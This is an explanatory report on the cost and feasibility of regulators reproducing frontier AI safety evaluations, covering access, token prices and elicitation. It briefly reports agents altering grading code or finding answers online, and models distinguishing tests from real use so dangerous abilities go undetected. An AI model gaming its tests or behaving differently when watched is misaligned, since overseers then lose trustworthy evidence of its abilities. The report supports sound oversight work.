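# The cost and feasibility of regulators reproducing frontier AI evaluations

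## What rerunning an AI developer's safety tests involves

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, its developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and for the strength of its safeguards. These evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. Developers run most evaluations on their own models and report the results themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Governments test some models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI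 Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) has voluntary testing agreements with developers (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

When a developer reports that its new model falls below a danger threshold, a public authority must decide whether to believe the report. The authority may have the legal power to investigate further. From 2 August 2026, for example, the European Commission can demand information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

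In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its model "solves 20% of expert cyber tasks", below a danger threshold of 30%. The test had 50 tasks. The model attempted each one ten times and succeeded in 100 of the 500 attempts. It worked as an agent, meaning that it took many steps and used tools such as a command line. The software that supplied its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. Each attempt had a budget of two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes and that developers use to calculate charges.

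Real thresholds are seldom this precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave every one less than 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Many thresholds use words like "severe" instead of measurable conditions. When a threshold is undefined, an authority can check the number a developer reports but can't determine whether the model falls below the threshold.

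### Five levels of checking

The levels are ordered roughly from least to most expensive, though a long agent test can cost more than a small study with human participants. Recomputing and re-scoring are forms of reanalysis because the authority works from the developer's records without running the model.

| Level | What the authority does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recomputing | Redoes the statistics | The result of every attempt |
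| 2. Re-scoring | Grades the recorded attempts again | Full transcripts, tasks and scoring rules |
| 3. Rerunning | Runs the same tests on the same model | The model and everything the developer used to test it |
| 4. Independent testing | Runs its own tests in its own way | The model, plus its own tasks, scaffold and specialists |
| 5. Human studies | Repeats experiments in which people use the model | The model, a study protocol and participants |

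Recomputing takes an analyst and a spreadsheet. It catches arithmetic errors, and also faults that can remain when the arithmetic is correct. *New Report*, a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names three weaknesses of common approaches: unstated assumptions, confusion between different notions of performance, and wrong estimates of uncertainty. The invented claim could easily have the last two. A developer that treats its 500 attempts as independent evidence will report a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way, which keeps the result well below 30%. But if the model solved ten of the tasks every time and the other forty never, the evidence is closer to 50 results than to 500, and the range for its skill at tasks of this kind widens to roughly 9% to 31%. If the model instead solved each of the 50 tasks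 in two of its ten attempts, an attacker who can try each task ten times would complete them all. The average is 20% in both cases. Recomputing can tell them apart, but it has to take each row as true, so it can't distinguish successes the model got by cheating from real ones.

Re-scoring uses the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model read, wrote and did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which transcripts showed that a score was wrong. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to security exercises in online blogs or altered the grading code. Others were too low because graders had rejected good work or counted refusals as failures. The paper's own case study found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a public customer-service test about airline bookings.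 With those tasks removed, the share of tasks that models could solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. A developer's private cyber tests may have fewer faulty tasks or more.

For the invented claim, re-scoring might show that a faulty grader had rejected 60 sound solutions. The true rate would then be 160 out of 500, or 32%, which would put the model over the threshold. Re-scoring might also show that the model refused to try in 80 attempts, but a transcript of a refusal holds no evidence of what the model could have done. Re-scoring cannot reveal attempts that the developer never handed over, either. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large set and suggest selecting some, such as attempts that hit a limit or successes that came suspiciously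 fast. AI models can do much of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this costs less than running more tests, though they concede that repeated passes over million-token transcripts are expensive.

A rerun means the authority does not have to rely on the developer's records. It can expose a lucky run presented as typical, settings that the developer misdescribed, and attempts that it left out. The authority needs to decide beforehand how close the two results must be to count as a match. Two honest runs of 500 attempts can differ by about five points through chance alone, so a second result of 24% would not contradict the first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government testing bodies, also warns that outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, and that the same model can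 show materially different abilities depending on who serves it and how. It tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps. This is sensible, but an authority that keeps adjusting its set-up until its results match the developer's is less independent of the developer.

The larger weakness of a rerun is that it repeats any flaws in the original test. If the scaffold was clumsy or the token budget too small, the authority will get 20% again and confirm an underestimate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit in which outsiders reproduce a sample of a company's internal evaluations. They expect it to catch negligence and the selective reporting of favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in anything the auditors did not sample. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty",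 that such an audit would cost $1 million or more, and that a shorter one relying more on the company's word would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Both figures include interviews and document review, so neither shows the cost of a rerun alone.

In independent testing, the authority replaces the developer's method with its own tasks and its own elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Fresh tasks also guard against the model having been trained on the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has begun a programme on this principle, initially for models that handle images as well as text. If the authority's specialists build a better scaffold and the model now solves 45% of comparable tasks, they have learned that the threshold finding was wrong. They can't conclude that the developer misreported anything, since its 20% may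 be an accurate record of a weak test. To check both the finding and the developer's reporting, an authority has to run its own tests and also rerun the developer's.

Even good independent testing, including a rerun of the developer's own tests, can miss an ability that the model does not display. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

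The tests described so far measure the model working alone. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task they could not otherwise do, usually by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only, say, internet search. A model that solves 20% of cyber tasks by itself might turn an amateur into a competent intruder, or it might not help at all. Repeating an uplift study can reveal that the original result came from an unusual set of participants or from poor supervision of the comparison group. But these studies are slow, the volunteers may only loosely resemble real attackers, and many participants are needed. If 20% of unaided participants complete a task, detecting a rise to 40% requires about 80 people in each group, by the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Detecting a rise to 30% requires nearly 300 in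 each.

### What a rerun needs from the developer

A rerun makes the most detailed demands on the developer, because every difference between the two set-ups is a possible explanation for a difference in the results. The authority needs:

- The exact checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model that the developer tested. Hurel and colleagues note that tests before release typically use development checkpoints, so the authority also needs a way to establish how the released version differs.
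- A reduced-safeguard version, which refuses less, so that refusals do not hide ability. If the developer got its 20% from such a version and the authority receives the ordinary one, the rerun will come out low and look reassuring. The EU's code of practice lists versions with the fewest safety mitigations as part of adequate access for independent evaluators, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out.
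- The tasks, including the simulated computers and networks in which the agent works.
- The scaffold, with its prompts and tools.
- The settings: token budget, number of attempts, randomness, how much reasoning the model may do before answering, and which safeguards were on.
- The scoring rules, down to the instructions for any AI model that acts as grader, and the rule for combining attempts into one figure.

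Public reports rarely contain this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, checking for a bare minimum of information such as the randomness setting and the cap on output length. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. For agent tests, the evaluation plan and its limits were missing every time. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and test, the outside evaluator supplied about 17% of the basic items on average and the developer supplied none. The study covers only publications, and developers may well have the missing settings on file. An authority with legal powers could ask for them, but the study shows that an authority without such powers could hardly start a rerun.

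Developers have good reason to keep some material private, since people could misuse prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gravest claims are often the hardest to reproduce. According to the paper, when a company reports that outside testers found no dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons, it almost never publishes the protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold. The paper's main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI tested the model separately, but key sections of the risk assessment remain redacted and outsiders still cannot reproduce the safety claims. The paper proposes that reviewers see sensitive evidence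 in confidence, and that a claim should not count as grounds for "below threshold" if nobody outside the company may see the evidence for it. The proposal concerns papers at a machine-learning conference, but a regulator could adopt the same rule for far less than the cost of rerunning the tests.

Confidential access, where evaluators get it, is also incomplete. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. When the evaluation organisation METR tested an OpenAI model, all it received about the company's internal results was an attestation that they did not contradict METR's own. The paper sorts access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and receive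 minimal information; at the highest, they can inspect and alter its inner workings and receive comprehensive information.

A rerun doesn't fit any of these levels well. The lowest level gives nearly enough access to the model itself, because the paper counts checkpoints and reduced-safeguard versions as forms of query access. But a rerun also requires the full internal evaluation reports and the scaffold's design, which belong to the most generous grade of disclosure. An authority that gets access to a model's internals but accepts a summary of how the developer tested it will be well placed to do research but unable to rerun the tests.

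### The yearly cost

The work at all five levels fits into one identity:

**yearly cost = fixed cost of staff, tests and facilities + number of models × (computing + staff time + human studies)**

The fixed part covers a standing team, a stock of private tests and secure places to run them. The authority bears this cost even in a year with no releases. The part in brackets recurs with each model. "Staff time" there means work beyond what the standing team can absorb, such as work by contractors or extra specialists, because counting the same salaries in both parts would inflate the total. The number of models should include every version that needs a full round of testing, so a developer that changes its model late can raise the total cost without releasing any additional models.

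Reanalysis needs mostly staff time, and some computing if AI models read the transcripts. For a rerun, the main expense is computing. Independent testing also adds to the fixed cost, because somebody has to write the tasks and keep replacing those that models have mastered. The computing cost is the number of attempts multiplied by the tokens each one uses and the price of a token. For the invented claim, 500 attempts at up to two million tokens each would use up to a billion tokens to check one figure in the developer's report.

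## What the computing costs

At prices that AISI reported in July 2026, the billion tokens needed to rerun the invented claim would cost about $850 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They would cost about $12 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The formula is the same for both:

**computing cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + processors**

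In a rerun, the developer has already fixed the number of tasks and attempts. The tokens per attempt are harder to predict, because the token budget is only a maximum and attempts that succeed early use less. Grading is nearly free when a program can check the answer, as in cyber tests that ask an agent to find a hidden string of text, but expensive when an AI model has to mark long pieces of work. Processors add to the cost when the task requires them, for instance when the agent has to train a small model.

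Developers charge more for output, the tokens a model writes, than for input, the tokens it reads. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's list prices as $25 per million output tokens and $5 per million input tokens. Providers also discount cached tokens, meaning text that the model has recently read and the provider has kept in memory. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts these at around a tenth of the price of other tokens. An agent reads far more than it writes because it rereads the record of its earlier steps at every step, and most of that record can come from the cache. The average token in a long attempt can therefore cost much less than the advertised input price.

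### What public tests have cost

The most detailed public accounts of computing costs are for benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with fixed scoring. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports running nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 at the token prices of 24 September 2025, or about $500 per model per benchmark and a little under $2 per attempt. The benchmarks did not cover cybersecurity, so these figures are a guide to the cost of agent tests in general but only a loose guide to the cost of testing for dangerous abilities.

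Individual runs can cost far more than the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the total cost of 242 HAL runs at about $46,000, where a run is one agent's pass through a whole benchmark. The median run on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that call for web searches and reasoning, cost $140. The most expensive cost $2,829, before any discount for cached tokens. On a coding benchmark of 50 tasks, a single task cost between 8 cents and $32.

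Token prices explain much of this spread. In HAL's price list, a million input tokens cost $15 on Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison of agent set-ups in which costs differed 33-fold on identical tasks. Spending more did not reliably improve results. The agent in the GAIA run that cost over $2,800 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another answered 57.6% for $1,686. An authority can choose a cheaper scaffold if it designs its own test, but it has to use the developer's scaffold when it reruns a developer's test, even if that scaffold is wasteful.

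Grading and processor time add the most to the cost of tests that imitate research. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and an AI model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face estimates that evaluating one agent costs about $9,500, including about $8,000 for the agent's tokens and $1,320 for grading. These prices are for o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI models that are now well out of date. With o1 as the grader, grading would have cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempts. In MLE-bench, another OpenAI test, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and uses a processor for 24 hours in each. Processors account for about half of the $5,500 cost of one pass through the competitions, and cheaper tokens would not reduce that half.

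Public cyber tests can be much cheaper. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave several models three attempts at each of the 39 tasks in Cybench, a benchmark drawn from hacking competitions, and stopped any attempt that had cost more than about $2. For models that seriously attempted the tasks, the whole test cost between $30 and $95, not counting servers or staff time. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, which cost $1.64 in total. An authority without access to a version with reduced safeguards could get the same refusals and learn nothing about the model's ability.

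### How many repeats to pay for

Most of these prices cover one attempt per task. Repeating the tasks multiplies the whole cost, including grading and processors. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts at every task would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Whether repeated attempts are worth the money depends on where the uncertainty comes from. To find out, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, run a model ten times on each of 100 sample tasks and separate the variation between attempts at the same task from the variation in average results between tasks. Extra attempts reduce only the variation within tasks, so they add very little once that variation, divided by the number of attempts, is small compared with the variation between tasks.

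For the invented claim, the value of repeating each task depends on how the successes were spread. If the model always solved the same ten tasks and never the others, one attempt at each task would have given the same 20% for a tenth of the price. If it had a one-in-five chance on every task, one attempt at each would leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way instead of 3.5. The authority could learn which case is closer by recomputing the developer's results before spending anything on computing.

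### Why agent tests shrink so little

Another way to save money is to run fewer tasks. This works very well for question-and-answer tests because many of their thousands of short questions are redundant. A model that gets one school algebra question right will probably get the next one right too. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing for HELM, a large suite of language tests that Stanford released in 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group used 100 questions from a 14,000-question test to estimate scores on the whole test, with an error of about 2%.

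Agent tests have much less to cut. They usually contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each remaining task still requires a long attempt. The tasks are also poor substitutes for one another. Ndzomga measured how closely success on one task went with success on another in eight benchmarks and found average correlations from 0.03 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that the tasks were interchangeable. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a selection of tasks that represents the full test well for one scaffold may misrepresent it for another.

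Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that all or none of the agents solve can't show which agent is better. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information the result gives about its ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face gives the factor as 2 to 3.5. When tested on a scaffold that was not used to select the tasks, the best of the selection methods Ndzomga compared still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

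The selection preserved rankings much better than scores. At best, the selected tasks could predict 90% of the variation in full scores. That fell to 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold, and to 54% when Ndzomga chose the tasks using a random 80% of the agents and tested the choice on the rest. Rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but a regulator applying a danger threshold of 30% needs the score itself, because a new model that ranks third could be above or below the threshold.

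The more recent *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate the score itself. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as type, subject and length, then samples from each. For one OpenAI model on a 500-task coding benchmark, 100 tasks gave a score within 0.8 points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. This nearly fivefold saving is larger than Ndzomga's, and the method needs no records from earlier agents. But this is one favourable example. The method had the lowest typical error on only five of the ten benchmarks studied, and a purely random choice of 100 tasks would have missed the full score by only about three points on average.

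The invented claim has 50 tasks. If the model either always or never solves a given task, testing a random fifth of them, or ten tasks, would leave a margin of more than 20 points around the 20% score, which is too wide to tell whether the score is really below the 30% threshold. Small samples are better suited to catching large errors. Volunteers who add published tests to the open-source collection that Abbas and colleagues maintain often check their versions on a random sample, spending at most $100 or running 10% to 20% of the data. They investigate any result more than 5% away from the published one, and such gaps are fairly common.

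For independent testing, varying the tests may be a better way to save money. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts from HAL and a second collection of benchmarks. They scored the reliability of model rankings from 0 to 1 and estimated that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise it by less than 0.1, because each benchmark had been run with only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They projected that good planning of this kind could cut costs by up to 83%. These results also concern rankings, and they don't apply to a rerun, which has to keep the developer's scaffold and tasks. But an authority that wants to know about the model itself should probably pay for a second scaffold before paying for more tasks.

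### What government cyber tests cost

AISI's cyber tests are closer to what a regulator would need to repeat. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by April 2026, reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens each cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, limited its attempts to 1,000 steps. Those attempts cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

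Longer tests cost more. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced runs of 100 million tokens through simulated computer networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Opus figure is 85 cents per million tokens, while the list price for input is $5 per million, so nearly all of those tokens must have come from the cache.

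The rate of 85 cents per million tokens does not apply to every test, and it would give far too low an estimate for one made up of short attempts. HAL's 2.5 billion tokens cost about $16 per million, nearly twenty times as much. HAL used older models, some with much higher list prices, and at least some of its figures leave out the discount for caching. Its attempts also averaged only about 115,000 tokens, so there was less repeated text to cache.

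A much higher figure, $12,500 per attempt, has also circulated widely. Crosley, who once used it in a headline, traces it to an April 2026 essay by the writer Drew Breunig about AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Breunig multiplied the budget of 100 million tokens by $125, the model's price per million output tokens. The result is a ceiling, because an attempt could cost that much only if the model wrote all 100 million tokens and read none. If it had only read tokens, with no caching, the attempt would have cost $2,500. Crosley instead scales up the cost of the $85 Opus run, since Mythos Preview's list prices are five times higher, and arrives at a few hundred dollars. That is also an estimate, because AISI has not published the cost of a run that completed the attack, and a model that gets further may write more.

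These prices are enough to estimate the cost of a realistic rerun. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers, draws on tests in which each model made five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The 355 attempts per model would cost $3,550 at the average of $10 each, or $21,300 if every attempt cost $60. As a check, if every attempt used its full 50 million tokens at 85 cents per million, the total would be about $15,100.

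The same study used six other sets of tasks, in areas including mathematics, medicine and software. Five attempts at every task in all seven sets would use at most 46 billion tokens for one model, which would cost about $39,000 at the Opus rate of 85 cents per million. Most attempts would end before reaching their limits, so the actual token count would be lower. But the medical and general-knowledge questions involve less rereading, so their tokens would cost more than 85 cents per million.

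Larger token budgets raise the cost. All ten models in the cyber tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a developer might reasonably allow a billion per attempt. Repeating 500 such attempts would take 500 billion tokens and cost $425,000 at the Opus rate.

The choice of model can change these totals more than any other term in the formula. The prices below for the first three models come from AISI's July figures. Those for the two Mythos models are the Opus rate scaled by list price, using Crosley's figures. All the totals assume that every attempt uses its full budget and that each model has the same mix of cached, input and output tokens.

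| Model | Average price per million tokens | 355 attempts of 50 million tokens | 500 attempts of a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.012 | $210 | $6,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.46 | $8,200 | $230,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.85 | $15,100 | $425,000 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $1.70 | $30,200 | $850,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $4.25 | $75,400 | $2.1 million |

An authority that tests a model before release often won't know which row applies, because the model may not have a public price yet. A budget based on Opus 4.6 would have been five times too small for Mythos Preview, which came out two months later. If the developer supplies the computing for free, these sums estimate what the developer gives up.

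### Whether testing is becoming too expensive

Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists who test frontier agents now run out of money before they run out of technical skill. AISI is less concerned. It says larger token budgets don't mean "that costs per run will become unmanageable", and attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats.

The two positions are mostly about different tests. Hugging Face's complaint applies to tests that occupy processors for hours or need an AI model to mark long work. It also applies to surveys of many models. For example, running PaperBench three times on each of six models would cost over $150,000. AISI's statement applies to cyber tests of a single model, in which a program checks the answers and most tokens come from the cache. Affordability also depends on the buyer, since a national institute can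 spend $21,300 on one test of one model and a doctoral student can't.

AISI's reassurance also weakens as token budgets grow. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before. An attempt that costs $10 today could cost $850 with a billion tokens. Hundreds of such attempts would be a serious expense for a public body too.

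The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly, by five to ten times a year, from April 2024 to November 2025. Their evidence is strongest for science and mathematics questions. For coding, they had so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall at all.

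Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that both trends can hold at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, a new record score costs ten times as much as the last one. They give the example of OpenAI spending about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

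Falling prices do little to reduce the cost of reruns. The fall comes largely from newer models that reach an old score more cheaply, but a rerun needs the model that the developer tested. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in which the price of an existing proprietary model had changed, so an authority that waits a year to save money will probably pay the same price, if the model is still available. The cost of testing each new model to its full capability may keep rising. If AISI's $3,550 cyber test followed the trend for the best models, it would cost between $32,000 and $1.2 million after two years. That range is too wide for planning, but even the low end is nine times the current cost.

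Cheaper models also make the expensive tests more urgent. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that an ability that is expensive to bring out today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use, so testers who avoid the expense now will have less warning. In a short talk in May 2025, Cottier gave a rough figure, without a breakdown, suggesting that thorough and timely testing might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

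### Results from thousands of agents

Some results now come from searches far larger than any of these tests. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is a century of work for a single agent. If each used 100 million tokens, as much as one of AISI's long network runs, the search took a trillion tokens and would have cost $850,000 at the Opus 4.6 rate. The token count and the rate are both guesses, so the true cost could be several times higher or lower. One repetition would give little evidence of how often such a search succeeds, and ten would cost $8.5 million on the same assumptions.

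Checking the Navier–Stokes proof costs very little by comparison. A computer can verify it step by step, so a mathematician can confirm it on ordinary hardware without access to OpenAI's agents. Some dangerous abilities are also cheap to confirm. If a developer reports that its agents broke into a well-defended test network, an authority can replay the attack to see whether it works. This would confirm what the agents achieved, but not how often they would succeed or how much help they had. Checking the proof, for example, can't settle a dispute over whether OpenAI took up the method after hearing of a mathematician's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

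Developers' most important safety claims are usually that a model can't do something. If 10,000 agents search for an attack and fail, that doesn't prove an attack is impossible. An authority can read the transcripts to judge whether the search was serious, but it has to pay for a better search to find out whether one would have succeeded.

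## Bringing out a model's full ability

An agent that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused, mishandled a tool or misread its instructions. A score counts all these failures alike, so it is a lower limit on the model's ability, and a better test might show more.

If an authority gets a higher score than the developer, the developer's score was an underestimate, unless the model cheated. But if the developer reports 45% on its cyber tasks and the authority gets 20%, the most likely explanation is that the authority's test was weaker. If the authority relied on its own score, it would clear a model that the developer had found to be over the 30% threshold.

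CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, so part of the gap may be due to DeepSeek choosing tests that favored its model. But CAISI also stopped agents' attempts at between 500,000 and a million tokens, by a weighted count. It says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget. CAISI gave every model in the comparison the same budget and scaffold, so its ranking is more dependable than its absolute scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of science questions to rule out errors in its set-up, but a question-and-answer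 test can't reveal a weak scaffold.

### What a larger token budget changes

The fullest evidence on token budgets comes from the AISI study whose cyber tests supplied some of the cost estimates above. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 cyber tasks and five models on a simulated network, bringing the total to twelve models. Each model made five attempts per task, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

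The scaffold for the main benchmarks was a simple loop in which the model acted, saw the result and acted again. When the record of earlier steps grew too long, the model summarised it. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, which counted as a success if any answer was correct. The researchers ran five attempts in which they told the model whether each answer was right, and another five in which they only acknowledged receiving it. In the cyber tests, the model always learned whether it had succeeded.

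The table shows how much scores rose between the highest limit that published tests typically use and the limit in the study. The gains are averages over the six models, with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
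| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The software tests gained little partly because people already run them with large budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the typical limit of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The researchers add that the scaffold or the AI grader may also have held down the HealthBench scores.

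Giving a model more attempts sometimes raised scores when giving it longer ones did not. When the researchers divided the same total budget among ten short attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose only three to six points on the other three benchmarks, where an agent needs a long run to make progress.

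Feedback also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when it was told whether each one was right, and nine points when it wasn't. An authority rerunning a test has to give the model the same feedback as the original did. If it designs its own test, it should consider what feedback a real attacker would get. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an exploit worked, while someone following a model's advice on a biological weapon may not find out for weeks.

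AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. The effect looks larger when expressed as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million.

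For the best current models, AISI estimates a rise from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less reliable because the longest task in the suite, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to show what the best models can do, but it keeps that limit for tracking progress. The fixed limit makes old and new models comparable, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. An authority could also track progress with a small fixed limit, but it would need a second, larger one to judge whether a model is dangerous. Using only the small limit underestimates models by a growing amount, because newer models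 make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might score 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each doubling of the budget. The model in the invented claim scored 20% with a limit of 2 million tokens. If it improved at the same rate, it would reach the 30% danger threshold at about 7 million tokens. The developer's finding would then hold only for attackers who stop after spending less than $2 on an attempt.

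### How many tokens are enough

Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI finds that the relationship follows a power law:

**tokens needed = constant × (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0**

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if a is 1, and five times as many if a is 0.7. AISI fitted the law to the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* attributes the pattern to longer tasks containing more work, which is also why they would cost more in human wages. Redwood distinguishes this from a less efficient use of tokens, in which a model near the limit of its ability needs more and more tokens for each further improvement.

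The law is too rough to set a budget precisely. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Taken literally, those figures rise faster than an exponent of 1 allows. The fit also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which may need far more tokens. But the law explains why a fixed budget hides the most worrying abilities first, since the attempts it cuts short are mostly at the longest tasks. AISI's simulated corporate attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

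An attempt that hits its limit is unfinished rather than wrong. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats the outcome of such attempts as unknown, as medical statisticians do for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Suppose that 250 of the 400 failures in the invented claim had run out of tokens. The result should then be reported as 20% solved, 30% failed and 50% unfinished, and a higher token limit could in principle raise the score to as much as 70%. Anyone with the transcripts can count the unfinished attempts.

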